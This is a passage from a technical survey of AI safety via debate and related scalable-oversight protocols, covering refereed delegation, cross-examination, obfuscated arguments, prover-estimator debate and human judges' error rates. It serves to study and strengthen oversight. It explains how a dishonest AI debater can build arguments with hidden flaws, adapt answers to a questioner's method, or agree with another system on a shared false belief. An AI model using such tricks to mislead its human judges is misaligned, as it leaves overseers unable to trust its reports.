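Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency checks might also catch deliberate lies, if telling the truth makes it easier to be consistent. A lying witness has to work out what would have happened if the lie were true, instead of just remembering what did happen. This is hard for people under questioning, but much easier for an answerer who can work out the consequences of a lie faster than the questioner can think of questions.

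An answerer who remembers earlier questions has a further advantage. If he knows the questioner's method and she asks for f(65) and then f(60), he can tell that she wants f(5). To make her believe that f(5) is 90, he can answer truthfully for f(65) and then give f(60) as 62 instead of 16. The guarantee of a 2% error rate depends on him giving the same reply to each question whatever she asked before.

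With an AI system, she can come close to this by putting each question to a fresh copy that hasn't seen the others, or by rewinding a single copy, as Guan and colleagues do. Questioning two answerers in separate rooms has a similar effect. Fresh copies can't adjust their replies to match each other, but they can all repeat a false answer that the system learned in training.

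## Setting two answerers against each other

A questioner with two answerers can use each to find the other's mistakes. Suppose Adam and Ben each run the same program for 2²⁰ steps, about a million, and report different results. If one of them is honest, the questioner can find out which by asking 20 questions and checking a single step.

### Halving the disagreement

She first asks both for the program's state, meaning the contents of its memory, after half of the steps. If their answers match, their disagreement begins in the second half of the steps, and otherwise it begins in the first. She repeats this process on the half where it begins, and keeps halving until one step is left. Adam and Ben agree on the state before that step but not after it, so she carries out the step herself.

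The table shows this for a program with 16 steps, which starts from 1 and multiplies by 3 at each step, modulo 101.

| State after step | Adam | Ben | Steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 57 | 1 to 16 |
| 8 | 97 | 97 | 9 to 16 |
| 12 | 80 | 83 | 9 to 12 |
| 10 | 65 | 65 | 11 and 12 |
| 11 | 94 | 95 | 11 |

She works out that 3 × 65 is 195, which counts as 94, so Ben is wrong. Each doubling of the program's length adds only one question.

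Knowing her method or hearing her earlier questions doesn't help Ben, because any reply he gives leaves her with a shorter stretch of steps where he and Adam agree at the start and disagree at the end. With a single answerer, she needed unpredictable challenges or fresh copies to get similar protection. With two, she needs Adam to be honest, but she doesn't need to know which of them is.

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum built a practical system on this idea in *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013). A client rents several computers and gets the right result if even one is honest, whereas a majority vote would need most of them to be. Because a program's memory may be huge, the computers send short fingerprints of it and, at the end, reveal only the entries used in the disputed step. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) calculates that the client's work grows with the logarithm of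 the number of steps plus the logarithm of the memory's size. The method assumes that nobody can find two different memories with the same fingerprint.

In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) apply the method to training neural networks. The client finds the training step where the two companies' results first differ, then the single operation within it, and repeats that operation with about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model. But two honest companies can disagree because computers round their results. In standard computer arithmetic, (1 + 10¹⁶) − 10¹⁶ is 0, while 1 + (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) is 1, and different chips add numbers in different orders. Arun and colleagues wrote software that fixes the order, which slows down a small language model by about 60%. They estimate that the whole method takes less than ten times as much computing as the training alone, compared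 with at least 10,000 times as much for a cryptographic proof.

### Why debate reaches PSPACE

Few claims take the form of a program that two parties can run. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a more general contest in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and that system wins and the other loses.

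For example, a user asks where to go on holiday. One system answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The systems follow this one line of argument instead of listing everything that matters about the two places, and a system that changes its answer to Hawaii halfway through loses. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

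In the chess example, if only one line of play defeats White's plan, a questioner who picks Black's replies at random will almost never find it. In a debate, Adam plays White and Ben plays Black, and if Ben knows the refutation, he plays it. The questioner checks that the moves are legal and looks at the final position. With best play on both sides, Adam wins exactly when White can force mate.

Every problem in PSPACE translates into a claim of this kind, in which "there is a move" alternates with "for every reply". Adam makes the choices for "there is" and Ben makes those for "for every". Drucker recounts in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* that Chandra and Stockmeyer proved the underlying theorem in 1976, in work on what theorists call alternation. The questioner can settle the problems in P without any statements, and those in NP with one statement from Adam. Each further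 exchange may let her settle more problems, and if the number of exchanges can grow moderately with the size of the problem, she can settle every problem in PSPACE.

A questioner can also check answers to any problem in PSPACE with a single answerer. One advantage of debate is that an honest answerer only has to find the right moves, whereas the sum-check protocol requires him to do a calculation over every line of play.

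Debate also works when steps depend on an oracle, where proofs by a single answerer can fail. The standard example was whether an oracle answers "yes" for an odd number of the roughly one billion strings with 30 bits. Suppose Adam says the number is odd and Ben says it is even. The questioner asks both about the first half of the strings. If they agree on that half, they must disagree on the other. She then splits the half they disagree about and repeats the process. After 30 questions they disagree about a single string, and she asks the oracle about it, so she never has to evaluate a polynomial at a point that doesn't correspond to a question the oracle can answer.

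Two older results on competing answerers lack this second advantage because their techniques fail when steps depend on an oracle. Condon, Feigenbaum, Lund and Shor showed that the questioner needs to read only a fixed number of bits of the debate, however long it is, if she picks them at random and accepts a small chance of error. Feige and Kilian found debates for PSPACE with fewer rounds than a single answerer is known to need.

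### Cross-examination and pointers

A debater can get away with a lie in a debate by using a word in two senses. There are four primes below 10 (2, 3, 5 and 7). Ben claims there are five: three between 0 and 5, and two between 5 and 10. If Adam challenges the first count, Ben lists 2, 3 and 5. If Adam challenges the second, Ben lists 5 and 7. Each list is defensible, but together they count 5 twice.

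*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes research at OpenAI that added *cross-examination* to deal with such moves. Each side may question separate copies of the other, and no copy sees what the others were asked. Adam asks one copy of Ben whether "between 0 and 5" includes 5, and another whether "between 5 and 10" does. If both say yes, Adam can attack the addition, and if either says no, he can attack that copy's list.

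Since the copies of Ben can't adjust their replies to each other, Ben has in effect committed to a document that may be far too long to write down. This lets the questioner check claims in NEXP, rather than only those in PSPACE. If Ben claims that he can colour a map of 2¹⁰⁰ countries with three colours, Adam looks for two neighbours that Ben would colour alike. The questioner then asks one copy of Ben for the first country's colour and another copy for the second's.

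In theory, *pointers* go further still. The answerers commit to a record of any size and pass each other addresses within it. The questioner can then settle any problem in which a "yes" has a finite proof, however long. This class of problems, called RE, includes whether a given program eventually halts. To show that a program halts, the honest answerer gives a record of the whole run up to the point where it stops, and the other answerer has to find a faulty step.

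| Problems | What competing answerers need, even with an oracle | What is enough when every step has a formula |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | Ordinary debate | One answerer |
| NEXP | Cross-examination of separate copies | Two answerers who may conspire but can't communicate |
| RE | Pointers into a record of any size | Two conspiring answerers who share quantum entanglement |

The assumptions get harder to believe further down the table. All of these results assume that the honest side plays perfectly. For NEXP, the honest side must also store a colouring of about 10³⁰ countries, or find the flaw in one. For RE, it needs unlimited memory, which no real computer has. Cross-examination itself is realistic because fresh copies of an AI system are easy to make, and it is also useful for much smaller problems.

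### How many bits the questioner reads

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure how much of a debate the questioner has to read. They define *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits she can read and still always reach the right verdict when the honest side plays well. The count includes bits of the original input as well as bits of the debate, which may be as long as the answerers like.

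Suppose a calculation has 2²⁰ gates, each of which combines two bits into one, as "and" and "or" do. Adam claims that the result is 0 and writes down the value of every gate. Ben then names one gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. (If Adam wrote 1 for the last gate, Ben names that gate.) The questioner reads 23 bits: 20 to learn which gate Ben named, one for its value and two for its inputs. In general she needs at most log(size) + 3 bits, where log(size) is the number of doublings from 1 to the number of gates.

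She can't do much better. If the verdict can depend on any of *n* input bits, then for each bit there must be some course of the debate in which she reads it. Her first reading is at a fixed place, the second at one of two places depending on what she found, the third at one of four, and so on. Twenty readings can cover only about a million places, so an input of a million bits takes about 20. Picking places at random saves her at most about three readings in the worst case, if she may be wrong up to a third of the time. The older result about a fixed number of bits doesn't contradict this, because there the questioner can read the whole input without those readings being counted.

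The main theorem is that the problems she can settle by reading O(log *n*) bits, meaning at most some fixed multiple of log *n*, are exactly those in the class PSPACE/poly. These are the problems a PSPACE computation can solve when it is also given notes of moderate length, with the same notes used for every input of a given length.

Debate reaches this far because every PSPACE problem has a debate that a computer can judge in moderate time. The computer's judging is a calculation made of gates, so Adam can write out those gates too, and Ben can name a faulty one. The questioner then doesn't have to read the debate that the computer judged. Conversely, if she reads only a few bits, most of a very long debate can never matter, so the answerers can leave it out. The instructions on where to look next then fit on the crib sheet, and a computer with moderate memory can work out who would win.

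An input of a million bits may need more than the 20 or so queries that Brown-Cohen and colleagues say are enough however complex the problem is. Twenty is roughly the minimum, and the theorem allows any fixed multiple of it. If judging the debate takes *n*³ gates, their method has the judge read 63 bits, which is still very little.

Nobody knows how to prove that some problem in NP needs noticeably more readings than the minimum. Suppose someone showed that a problem with 2²⁰ input bits needs 26 readings, six more than the minimum. Since log(size) + 3 readings are always enough, every circuit for the problem would have at least 2²³ gates, or eight per input bit. The best lower bound Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite for any explicit problem in NP is about five per input bit. Many theorists expect the hardest problems in NP to need vastly more gates than that, but nobody has proved it. Such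 a proof would therefore be a breakthrough in circuit theory.

### Honest answerers with limited computing power

These theorems assume that both answerers have unlimited computing power, which an AI system doesn't have. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) seek debates that the honest side can win with little more work than solving the problem takes, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. If solving the problem takes T steps, the honest side needs about T log T steps, ignoring constant factors. For a problem that takes 2²⁰ steps (about a million), that is roughly 20 million.

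The simplest version uses cross-examination. Adam works through the whole problem and records every step, including his prediction of each human judgement the problem depends on. Ben checks the record and points to one step. If that step is a human judgement, the questioner has a careful person make that judgement. She needs only one, whether the record contains ten thousand or ten million. When a single answerer claimed that all 10,000 replies to complaints were fair, she had to check nearly all of them herself, but now Ben points her to an unfair one.

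A problem qualifies if a person with enough time could check the answer by reading a complete written record of moderate length. Adam can also propose the solution, as long as the record shows that it works. A long contract qualifies if people can judge it clause by clause. The chess claim doesn't, because a full record would have to cover every reply by Black. A neural network's ability to tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina doesn't qualify either, because no written record explains it.

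People also disagree with each other, so a second version replaces yes-or-no judgements with probabilities. Suppose a researcher wants to combine all the good studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. Adam leaves one study out and says that a person would find a clear flaw in it with probability 3/4. If Ben objects, human raters judge the study, and Adam wins if close to three quarters of them find a clear flaw.

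A liar can also fake the random steps in a record. If a record shows 100 coin tosses that all came up heads, no single toss is implausible. To prevent this, Adam and Ben each supply a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers, drop any whole part, and use the result to decide the random step. If either of them picks at random, the other can't influence the result.

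The number of judgements in this version depends on how sensitive the conclusion is to them. A procedure is *K-Lipschitz* if changing the probabilities of the judgements by at most a small amount *δ* changes the probability of the conclusion by at most *Kδ*. The number of judgements grows with *K*² but not with the length of the record.

The constant number of judgments is large. With the constants in the published protocol and *K* equal to 1, the raters have to judge the disputed step about 20 million times. At ten seconds each, that is about 28 years of full-time work for one person. Better constants would reduce this number, and a version checked in Lean uses different ones. But the questioner has to tell whether Adam's probability is off by 1/600, and an ordinary opinion poll with that margin of error needs about 350,000 people. If a contract is fair only when all 200 clauses are, and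 each clause is nearly certain to pass, *K* is close to 200 and the number of judgments rises from 20 million to about 800 billion.

### What the numbers mean for a person

Of the 23 bits in the circuit example, 20 are an address, which a computer can look up for her. She makes only one decision. Anyone can make it if the disputed step is whether "true and false" gives "true". Deciding whether a clause is fair to a tenant also counts as one bit, but it may take a lawyer an hour.

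A step may also contain words that the judge doesn't know. In an example from *AI safety via debate*, the debaters agree that the free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. They disagree about whether the free functor is therefore unique. A person who has never heard of a functor can see that this conclusion follows. The paper raises two concerns, that people may not be reliable at this and that a debater could slip in a statement that only looks logical. It also considers debates of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three at a time. Three is enough in theory, just as an amateur can referee a game of Go by checking each move and counting the score, but people may judge less well that way.

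An honest answerer can lose because of a single error. If Adam predicts human judgements correctly 98% of the time, his record of 10,000 replies contains about 200 mistakes. Ben can win by pointing to any one of them, even if Adam's conclusion is right. The theory avoids this by letting the honest side consult the oracle at every step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras leave open whether the method would still work if the answerers knew human judgement only approximately.

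The guarantees also disappear if both answerers lie. If every answerer in a group cheats, the protocol of Arun and colleagues always catches all but one, then accepts the last one's result. If two AI systems learned the same false belief in training, they will agree on it, and the questioner will have no disagreement to follow. *Outsourcing Computation* (2019) proposes a large reward for an answerer who breaks a conspiracy and tells the truth. Training AI systems on debates that only one can win gives them a similar incentive, but an incentive can't help a system expose an error it doesn't know about.

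Even an honest opponent has to be skilled enough to show why a wrong answer is wrong. If two strong but imperfect chess engines play out the disputed position and White wins, Black may still have had a defence that neither engine found. In the circuit example, Ben could find the faulty gate by repeating the whole calculation, which took about a million steps. When an argument is too long for him to repeat, he may be sure its conclusion is false but unable to say which step is wrong.

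## Flaws that neither answerer can find

Debate needs an honest answerer who can point to the step where the opponent goes wrong. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI found that people often couldn't do this, even when they knew their opponent's conclusion was false.

Barnes and colleagues held debates about short physics puzzles. In one puzzle, an ice cube with a large air bubble in it floats in water, and the question is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. One debater defended the right answer and another a wrong one, before a judge who knew much less physics than either. The researchers wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Whenever they found a trick that helped the dishonest side, they changed the rules to stop it, for example by adding cross-examination.

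In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe a trick they had no fix for, which they call an *obfuscated argument*. The dishonest debater would give a long argument in plausible steps, and neither debater could locate the error in it. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, it was possible to construct one for every physics question they had been studying.

### How to build an argument with a lost error

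The dishonest debater doesn't know where the error is either, which helps him because he can't reveal it. Barnes and Christiano show how he can construct an argument in formal logic whose error he can't find.

Suppose Adam wants to defend a false claim F. He picks a claim A that, as far as anyone can tell, is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these assertions is false. If A is true, it doesn't imply F, and if A is false, the first assertion is wrong.

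If Ben doubts one of the two, call it S, Adam picks another even-odds claim, B, and asserts "B implies S" and "if B implies S, then S". Both assertions are true if S is true, but if S is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on whether B is true. Each round doubles the number of assertions and leaves exactly one false. After 20 rounds there are about a million, and someone who checks 1,000 at random has about one chance in a thousand of finding the false one.

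Adam picks sub-claims that an honest debater might make. Each should be likely to be true if his answer is right, about as likely to be true as false if it is wrong, and substantial enough to support his answer. After enough rounds, he either has a true claim to defend or has collected so many false assumptions that he can easily argue for his answer.

A more concrete example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers published as a factoring challenge. A fast test shows that it is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors. Suppose Adam claims that RSA-2048 is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. Ben knows that at least one of these two statements is false. If he could always tell which, whatever the value of X, he could find a factor by repeatedly halving the range, but nobody knows how to factor this number.

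### Why failing to find a flaw proves little

A judge might expect Ben to show her where Adam's argument goes wrong. Ben can answer that it has a mistake he can't find, but a liar can say the same about a sound argument. When Ben gives a correct proof that the primality test works, Adam can reply that it has a mistake somewhere and that he doesn't know where. In both cases the judge sees a long argument and a debater who objects to it without naming a step. Checking a few steps hardly helps her, because every step of the sound argument is right and so is nearly every step of the flawed one.

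She has one clue in this example. Finding a mistake in a fairly short proof is much easier than factoring a huge number, so Adam's failure to find one is better evidence than Ben's. This is why Barnes and Christiano don't think the factoring example would defeat debate in practice. They couldn't find a similar clue in the physics arguments.

The honest arguments were also long, and one error could overturn them. Barnes and Christiano describe two that had about 30 claims each when less than half of the argument had been written out. By then, the debaters' largest disagreement about any final claim was that one was nearly certain of it and the other was 96% sure. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater, which is hard for someone who doesn't know the subject.

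A judge can't reject an argument just because it differs from the debater's real reasons. An expert may know the answer through concepts and instincts he developed by solving many similar problems. To convince a layperson, he has to build a longer argument that doesn't rely on them, and his expertise may not help him find errors in that kind of argument.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough that someone could find a single flaw in it, or robust enough that it would be wrong only if it had many flaws. In complexity theory terms, debate between answerers with moderate computing power reaches only MA, the class of problems whose written proofs can be verified by a randomized checker, not PSPACE.

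### Answerers with unexplained judgement

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments by making Adam write out every step in a form a person could judge. This may be impractical if he has learned shortcuts that are very long when spelled out.

Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) models this with two oracles, one representing human judgement and the other the answerers' own trained judgement. Each returns "yes", "no" or "don't know". The answerers' oracle can answer every question the human one can, and more. A person could follow the reasons for any of its answers, but only after someone expands them into a possibly enormous number of steps.

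Suppose Adam solves a problem with 1,000 of these unexplained judgements, and each takes 1,000 steps to spell out for a person. A full record would have a million steps. It seems a debate could take only 2,000, because Adam would list his 1,000 judgements, Ben would dispute one, and Adam would spell out only that one. With three levels, the debate would need 3,000 steps instead of a billion.

But Adam can fill his list with questions that neither answerer can settle. For example, he can take 1,000 separate ranges and include a question for each about whether RSA-2048 has a prime factor in it. He answers "no" every time. RSA-2048 has only two prime factors, so at most two of these answers are wrong, and Ben doesn't know which to dispute. To be sure of exposing Adam, Ben would have to go through all of them, which would eliminate the saving.

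The post describes a possible way for Ben to show that Adam is bluffing. Ben picks two large primes, multiplies them, and asks a fresh copy of Adam whether the product has a factor in a given range. If the copy wrongly says "no", Ben reveals the primes. A reader pointed out that the copy could say it doesn't know. To count that against Adam, the judge would need some reason to think the two questions are equally hard, and according to the reply to the reader, nobody had found a useful way to formalise this. The method also doesn't work for every problem. For certain questions about cryptographic hash functions, making up a question whose answer Ben knows is as hard as answering one.

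### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, present a different solution, in which Ben doesn't have to find the false step. He only says how likely each step is to be true, and Adam has to show that these estimates are wrong. The version in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, revised in July 2026, works like this:

1. Adam answers the question, and Ben gives a probability that the claim is true.
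2. Adam splits the claim into sub-claims. He also says whether Ben's probability for the claim is too high, too low or about right.
3. Ben gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims.
4. A trusted random draw picks one of these combinations, and an agreed rule gives the verdict on the claim that follows from it. Averaged over many draws, this compares Ben's new probabilities with his old one. Adam gains points if the two differ in the direction he predicted, and loses points if they differ in the other.
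5. Adam picks a sub-claim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for it.
6. At the lowest level, a person's judgement replaces the random draw.

Whatever Adam gains, Ben loses. The stakes rise by a fixed factor each round, so that catching Ben late outweighs any earlier losses.

Suppose Adam gives a false argument with 100 sub-claims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. Ben says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be it. This is consistent with his view that the whole claim is false, and it gives each sub-claim a 99% chance of being true. Adam will almost certainly pick a true one, where Ben's estimate is off by only one percentage point, so Adam gains very little. If Adam splits that sub-claim in the same way, Ben's error shrinks to about a hundredth of a point.

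The soundness theorem extends this to any strategy Adam might use. Ben's estimates only have to be good enough that Adam can't tell them from the truth, on average over the questions. For every strategy of Adam's, Ben has a strategy that achieves this with a limited multiple of Adam's computing power. The multiple includes a factor of 2³*ᑫ*, where *q* is the number of sub-claims in each split. That factor is about 33,000 for five sub-claims and a billion for ten. The proof doesn't show how to build Ben, because it constructs his strategy using the correct answers. Developers would have to hope that training finds a strategy as good as the one the theorem describes.

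Ben can misuse his probabilities against an honest Adam. If a conclusion needs 100 sub-claims and all of them are true, Ben can insist that exactly one is false and give each a 99% chance of being true. Adam knows this is wrong, but he can show an error of only one percentage point on any single sub-claim.

The protocol therefore guarantees an honest Adam a win only if his argument is stable and he knows the answers to all of its sub-claims. A split is *ρ-stable* if, whenever each sub-claim has at most an *ε* chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a *ρε* chance of being wrong, even if the errors are related. If the conclusion needs all 100 sub-claims, *ρ* is 100, because errors with a 1% chance each can be arranged so that one always occurs. An honest Adam who has only an unstable argument for a true claim may lose, but instability never helps a liar win.

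The original definition of stability used conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. Chen, Li and Xun found and repaired the error, and joined the paper as authors.

The theorem also assumes that Ben can draw on the same knowledge as Adam. Two copies of one AI system nearly meet this assumption. Irving explains in the comments on the 2025 announcement that a stronger Adam, or one trained very differently, might steer arguments in ways that Ben couldn't defend against.

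Barnes praises the technical work in the same comments but doesn't think the protocol solves her original examples. The protocol rules out any argument in which errors can accumulate, including proofs. She points out that a judge could always stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and that the hard part is accepting honest arguments that look the same as obfuscated ones.

### Choosing a sub-claim at random

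*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen, 2026) describes a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem. Ben only works out how much the conclusion depends on each sub-claim, and no longer estimates whether the sub-claims are true.

Adam splits his claim into sub-claims and answers each one. When combined by a rule both sides have agreed on, such as a majority vote, these answers must give the conclusion he is defending. Ben then calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, Adam loses. Otherwise Ben picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and they repeat the process on that sub-claim. After *d* rounds, a person judges the last sub-claim.

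The measure of sensitivity is *fractional block sensitivity*, written *ρ*. Call a set of sub-claims *sensitive* if reversing Adam's answers to exactly those sub-claims would reverse the conclusion. Ben gives each sub-claim *i* a weight *tᵢ* of zero or more, and the weights in every sensitive set must add up to at least 1. Then *ρ* is the smallest total weight that meets these conditions:

*ρ* = min Σ *tᵢ*, where Σ *tᵢ* over the sub-claims in *B* is at least 1 for every sensitive set *B*.

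This is a *linear program*, a problem of minimising or maximising a sum subject to limits on other sums. Every linear program has a partner with the same solution value. The partner of this one gives weights to the sensitive sets instead, and maximises their total while the sets containing any one sub-claim have a combined weight of at most 1. A liar who wants to overturn a conclusion while keeping the chance of error in each sub-claim low faces this second problem, so *ρ* has the same value as in the definition of stability.

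For example, Adam claims that most of the 99 papers on a question are sound and support a certain statistical assumption. He lists 66 as supporting it. A majority needs 50, so his conclusion is false only if at least 17 of those 66 entries are wrong. A weight of 1/17 on each of the 66 meets the conditions, and no smaller total does, so *ρ* is 66/17, or about 3.9. For a two-thirds majority of a very large number of papers, it is 4. Ben picks one of the 66 at random, without reading any of them first. If Adam's conclusion is false, the chance that he misreported that paper is at least 17 in 66.

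The same reasoning works for any rule. Suppose Adam's answer to the current claim is false, and let *B* be the set of sub-claims he answered wrongly. Correcting them all would give the true conclusion, which is the opposite of his, so *B* is a sensitive set. The weights of the sub-claims in *B* therefore add up to at least 1. Ben picks each sub-claim with a chance equal to its weight divided by the total weight, and the total is at most *ρ*, so his chance of picking one in *B* is at least 1/*ρ*.

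If he does, Adam has to defend a false answer in the next round too, and the argument applies again. After *d* rounds, the chance that Adam has reached the judge with a false answer or has already lost is at least 1/*ρᵈ*.

The table shows what this means for five rounds with 99 sub-claims in each.

| Adam's argument in every round | *ρ* | *ρ*⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of the sub-claims are true, and a majority is enough | about 4 | about 1,000 |
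| 50 of the 99 are true, and a majority is enough | 50 | about 300 million |
| All 99 must be true | 99 | about 9.5 billion |

Running the debate *ρ*⁵ times gives at least a 63% chance of catching a liar, and three times as many runs give about 95%. When all 99 sub-claims must be true, *ρ*⁵ equals the number of questions at the bottom of the argument, so choosing at random takes no less work than checking every question.

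An honest Adam who knows the answers and keeps within the limit never loses, so a single loss exposes a liar. But this depends on the judge making no mistakes. If she were wrong 1% of the time, an honest Adam would lose about 10 of 1,000 runs.

The new protocol also has stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. They apply to each question separately instead of on average, and honesty is the best strategy for either side whatever the other does. Ben's strategy therefore no longer has to be fitted to Adam's, which should make training easier. His calculation may still be hard, because a complicated rule for 99 sub-claims can have an enormous number of sensitive sets. For a majority vote, he needs only the short sum above.

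### Why no protocol of this kind can do much better

Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound. Suppose every split in an argument has a sensitivity of at least *ρ*. Let an honest Ben and the judge work as one team, which can see the whole argument, ask Adam anything and make *m* queries to the oracle for human judgement. If the team is to reach the right verdict with a probability of at least 1 − *ε*, where *ε* is below one half, then

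*m* ≥ (1 − 2*ε*)*ρᵈ*.

For a *ρ* of 4, five rounds and a 1% chance of error, the team needs at least 1,004 queries.

Suppose first that the claim is true. The team asks each question at the bottom of the argument with some probability, and these probabilities add up to at most *m*. Sensitivity multiplies from one level to the next, so the whole argument has sensitivity at least *ρᵈ*. Therefore, the probabilities for some sensitive set of bottom questions add up to at most *m*/*ρᵈ*.

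Reversing the oracle's answers to the questions in that set makes the claim false, but the team can notice only if it asks one of those questions, which happens with probability at most *m*/*ρᵈ*. A reliable team accepts the true claim with probability at least 1 − *ε* and the false one with probability at most *ε*. These probabilities differ by at least 1 − 2*ε*, so *m*/*ρᵈ* must be at least 1 − 2*ε*.

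The bound counts Ben's checks and the judge's together, so a person doesn't necessarily have to make 1,004 judgements. Ben can do nearly all the checking by predicting what the person would say, then send her one question where he thinks Adam is wrong. According to a footnote in the paper, doubly-efficient debate already reduces the human queries to one, even for the most sensitive arguments. But the machines' work is still proportional to *qᵈ*, because Adam writes out every part of the argument.

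If each claim has 99 sub-claims, five levels require about 9.5 billion predictions. At a hundredth of a cent each, these would cost just under a million dollars, which might be worth paying for one very important decision. Ten levels would require about 9 × 10¹⁹ predictions, which nobody could afford.

The bound assumes that the bottom questions are all different. If 99 sub-claims came down to the same question, one query would settle them. The bound also treats human judgement as a black box, so a protocol could beat it by using patterns in people's judgements. Li and colleagues think further progress requires some such departure from these assumptions, but they consider it implausible that anyone could read human judgement like computer code, as the methods behind IP = PSPACE would require. The bound still applies to the ε-robust calculations of Chen, Kalai and Xi, because they are a special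 case in which *ρ* is at most about 1/*ε*.

### Whether sensitive arguments deserve suspicion

Li and colleagues regard the limit on sensitivity as natural. They think people should be very suspicious of an argument that relies on imprecise human judgements if an error in any one of them would overturn it. Arithmetic supports this view, since 99 independent judgements that are each 99% reliable are all right only 37% of the time. Even an honest person who defends a majority of 50 to 49 on the basis of such judgements hasn't shown much.

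Mathematical proofs are just as sensitive, since one false step can invalidate a proof of any length. People still accept proofs because the rules for each step are exact, though mathematicians have believed some false proofs for years. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that answerers prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean and debate only the less exact ones. This has become much more practical now that AI systems can write formal proofs millions of lines long.

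The division leaves out arguments that are sensitive but not formal, such as an argument that every clause of a contract is fair. An answerer may know that the contract is fair but have no other argument for it. He would lose under the protocol even though his claim is true, so a loss of this kind shows only that the answerer has no acceptable argument.

A questioner who would rather reject a good idea than accept a bad one is therefore right to be suspicious, but that suspicion isn't evidence against the idea. A proof that a primality test works is as sensitive as Adam's claims about the factors of RSA-2048, but mathematicians have concepts that let them see quickly whether a proposed lemma is wrong. So sensitivity isn't what made the physics arguments so hard to judge. Barnes would like a protocol that could tell whether the debaters understand an argument the way mathematicians understand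 such a proof, so that the judge could accept long and sensitive arguments when they do, but nobody has found one.

Obfuscated arguments may be rare. Barnes now thinks it plausible that her recipe for constructing them fails for many claims, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge fits together. She also suspects that the honest debaters in her experiments could have done better by relying more on independent lines of evidence, which make an argument more stable. But a judge may not be able to tell whether pieces of evidence are independent. Brown-Cohen and Irving also leave open how often people or AI systems can find stable arguments for the questions they care about.

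## Random and systematic errors by the human judge

Most theorems about debate assume that the judge decides the last disputed step correctly, but real judges make mistakes. A *random error* varies from one try to the next, as when a tired reader skips the word "not", so asking again removes it. A *systematic error* is one that judges share and repeat, such as a common misconception about probability, so asking again produces the same wrong answer.

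### How often people make mistakes in simple checks

Safety engineers have measured human error for decades in a field called *human reliability analysis*. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, which Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra wrote for the US nuclear regulator, compiles error rates from workplaces, simulators and experiments.

| Task | Error rate |
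|---|---|
| Noticing a signal or carrying out an action, at best | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| Diagnosing a fault, at best | 0.1% to 1% |
| Making a decision, at best | about 1% |
| Experienced technicians reading a digital meter | 4% to 6% |
| The same technicians reading an analogue meter | 11% to 14% |
| Nuclear operators checking several values shown as graphics | 11% |
| Nuclear operators checking several values shown as numbers | 20% |

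Many of the "at best" figures come from trained crews who had enough time and colleagues to check their work. People make many more errors when they feel rushed. In one experiment that Xing and colleagues describe, 120 students solved geometric analogies. With no time limit, they got 1.2% of the simple ones and 8.3% of the complex ones wrong. When the experimenters told them that each problem would soon vanish from the screen, they got 4.6% and 37.5% wrong, although they still had enough time.

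Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, reviewed about 25,000 papers and found 180 with suitable data on how working conditions affect errors. They estimate that time pressure makes an error at most about 11 times as likely, and an unfamiliar task at most about 17 times as likely, while boredom makes an error at most 40% more likely. A person judging the work of a much stronger reasoner will often be short of time and unfamiliar with the task.

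In inspection studies, researchers plant known errors and count how many of them people find. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) gave 60 students a spreadsheet with eight planted errors and took care that they didn't rush. Working alone, they caught 63%, about the same as in earlier studies of spreadsheets and program code. They then inspected it again in groups of three and caught 83%. Three people together would have caught 95% if each error had been equally easy to find and the students had missed errors independently. The groups caught fewer because some of the errors were hard for nearly everyone.

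A checker with a low overall error rate can still miss a large share of the errors. If 20 steps in 1,000 are wrong, a checker who approves every step is right 98% of the time but misses all 20 errors. Nakata argues in *Improving Human Reliability On Checking* that people drift towards approving everything because most things they check are fine, so they come to expect a "yes". He recommends asking questions whose answers the checker can't guess, such as "How bright is the light?" instead of "Is the light on?", so that she has to look.

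In a debate, the opponent points to the suspect step, but the judge still has to recognise the error once she sees it.

### Voting on each step

Suppose a judge is wrong about 2% of steps and an argument has 200 steps. The chance that she judges every step correctly is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2%. If five judges vote on each step and err independently, at least three of them will be wrong about once in 13,000 steps. The chance that all 200 majority verdicts are right is then about 98%, but this requires 1,000 judgements instead of 200.

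Voting by independent judges can overcome much higher error rates. If time pressure raised each judge's error rate from 2% to 22%, 37 judges per step would bring the chance of a correct result back to 98%.

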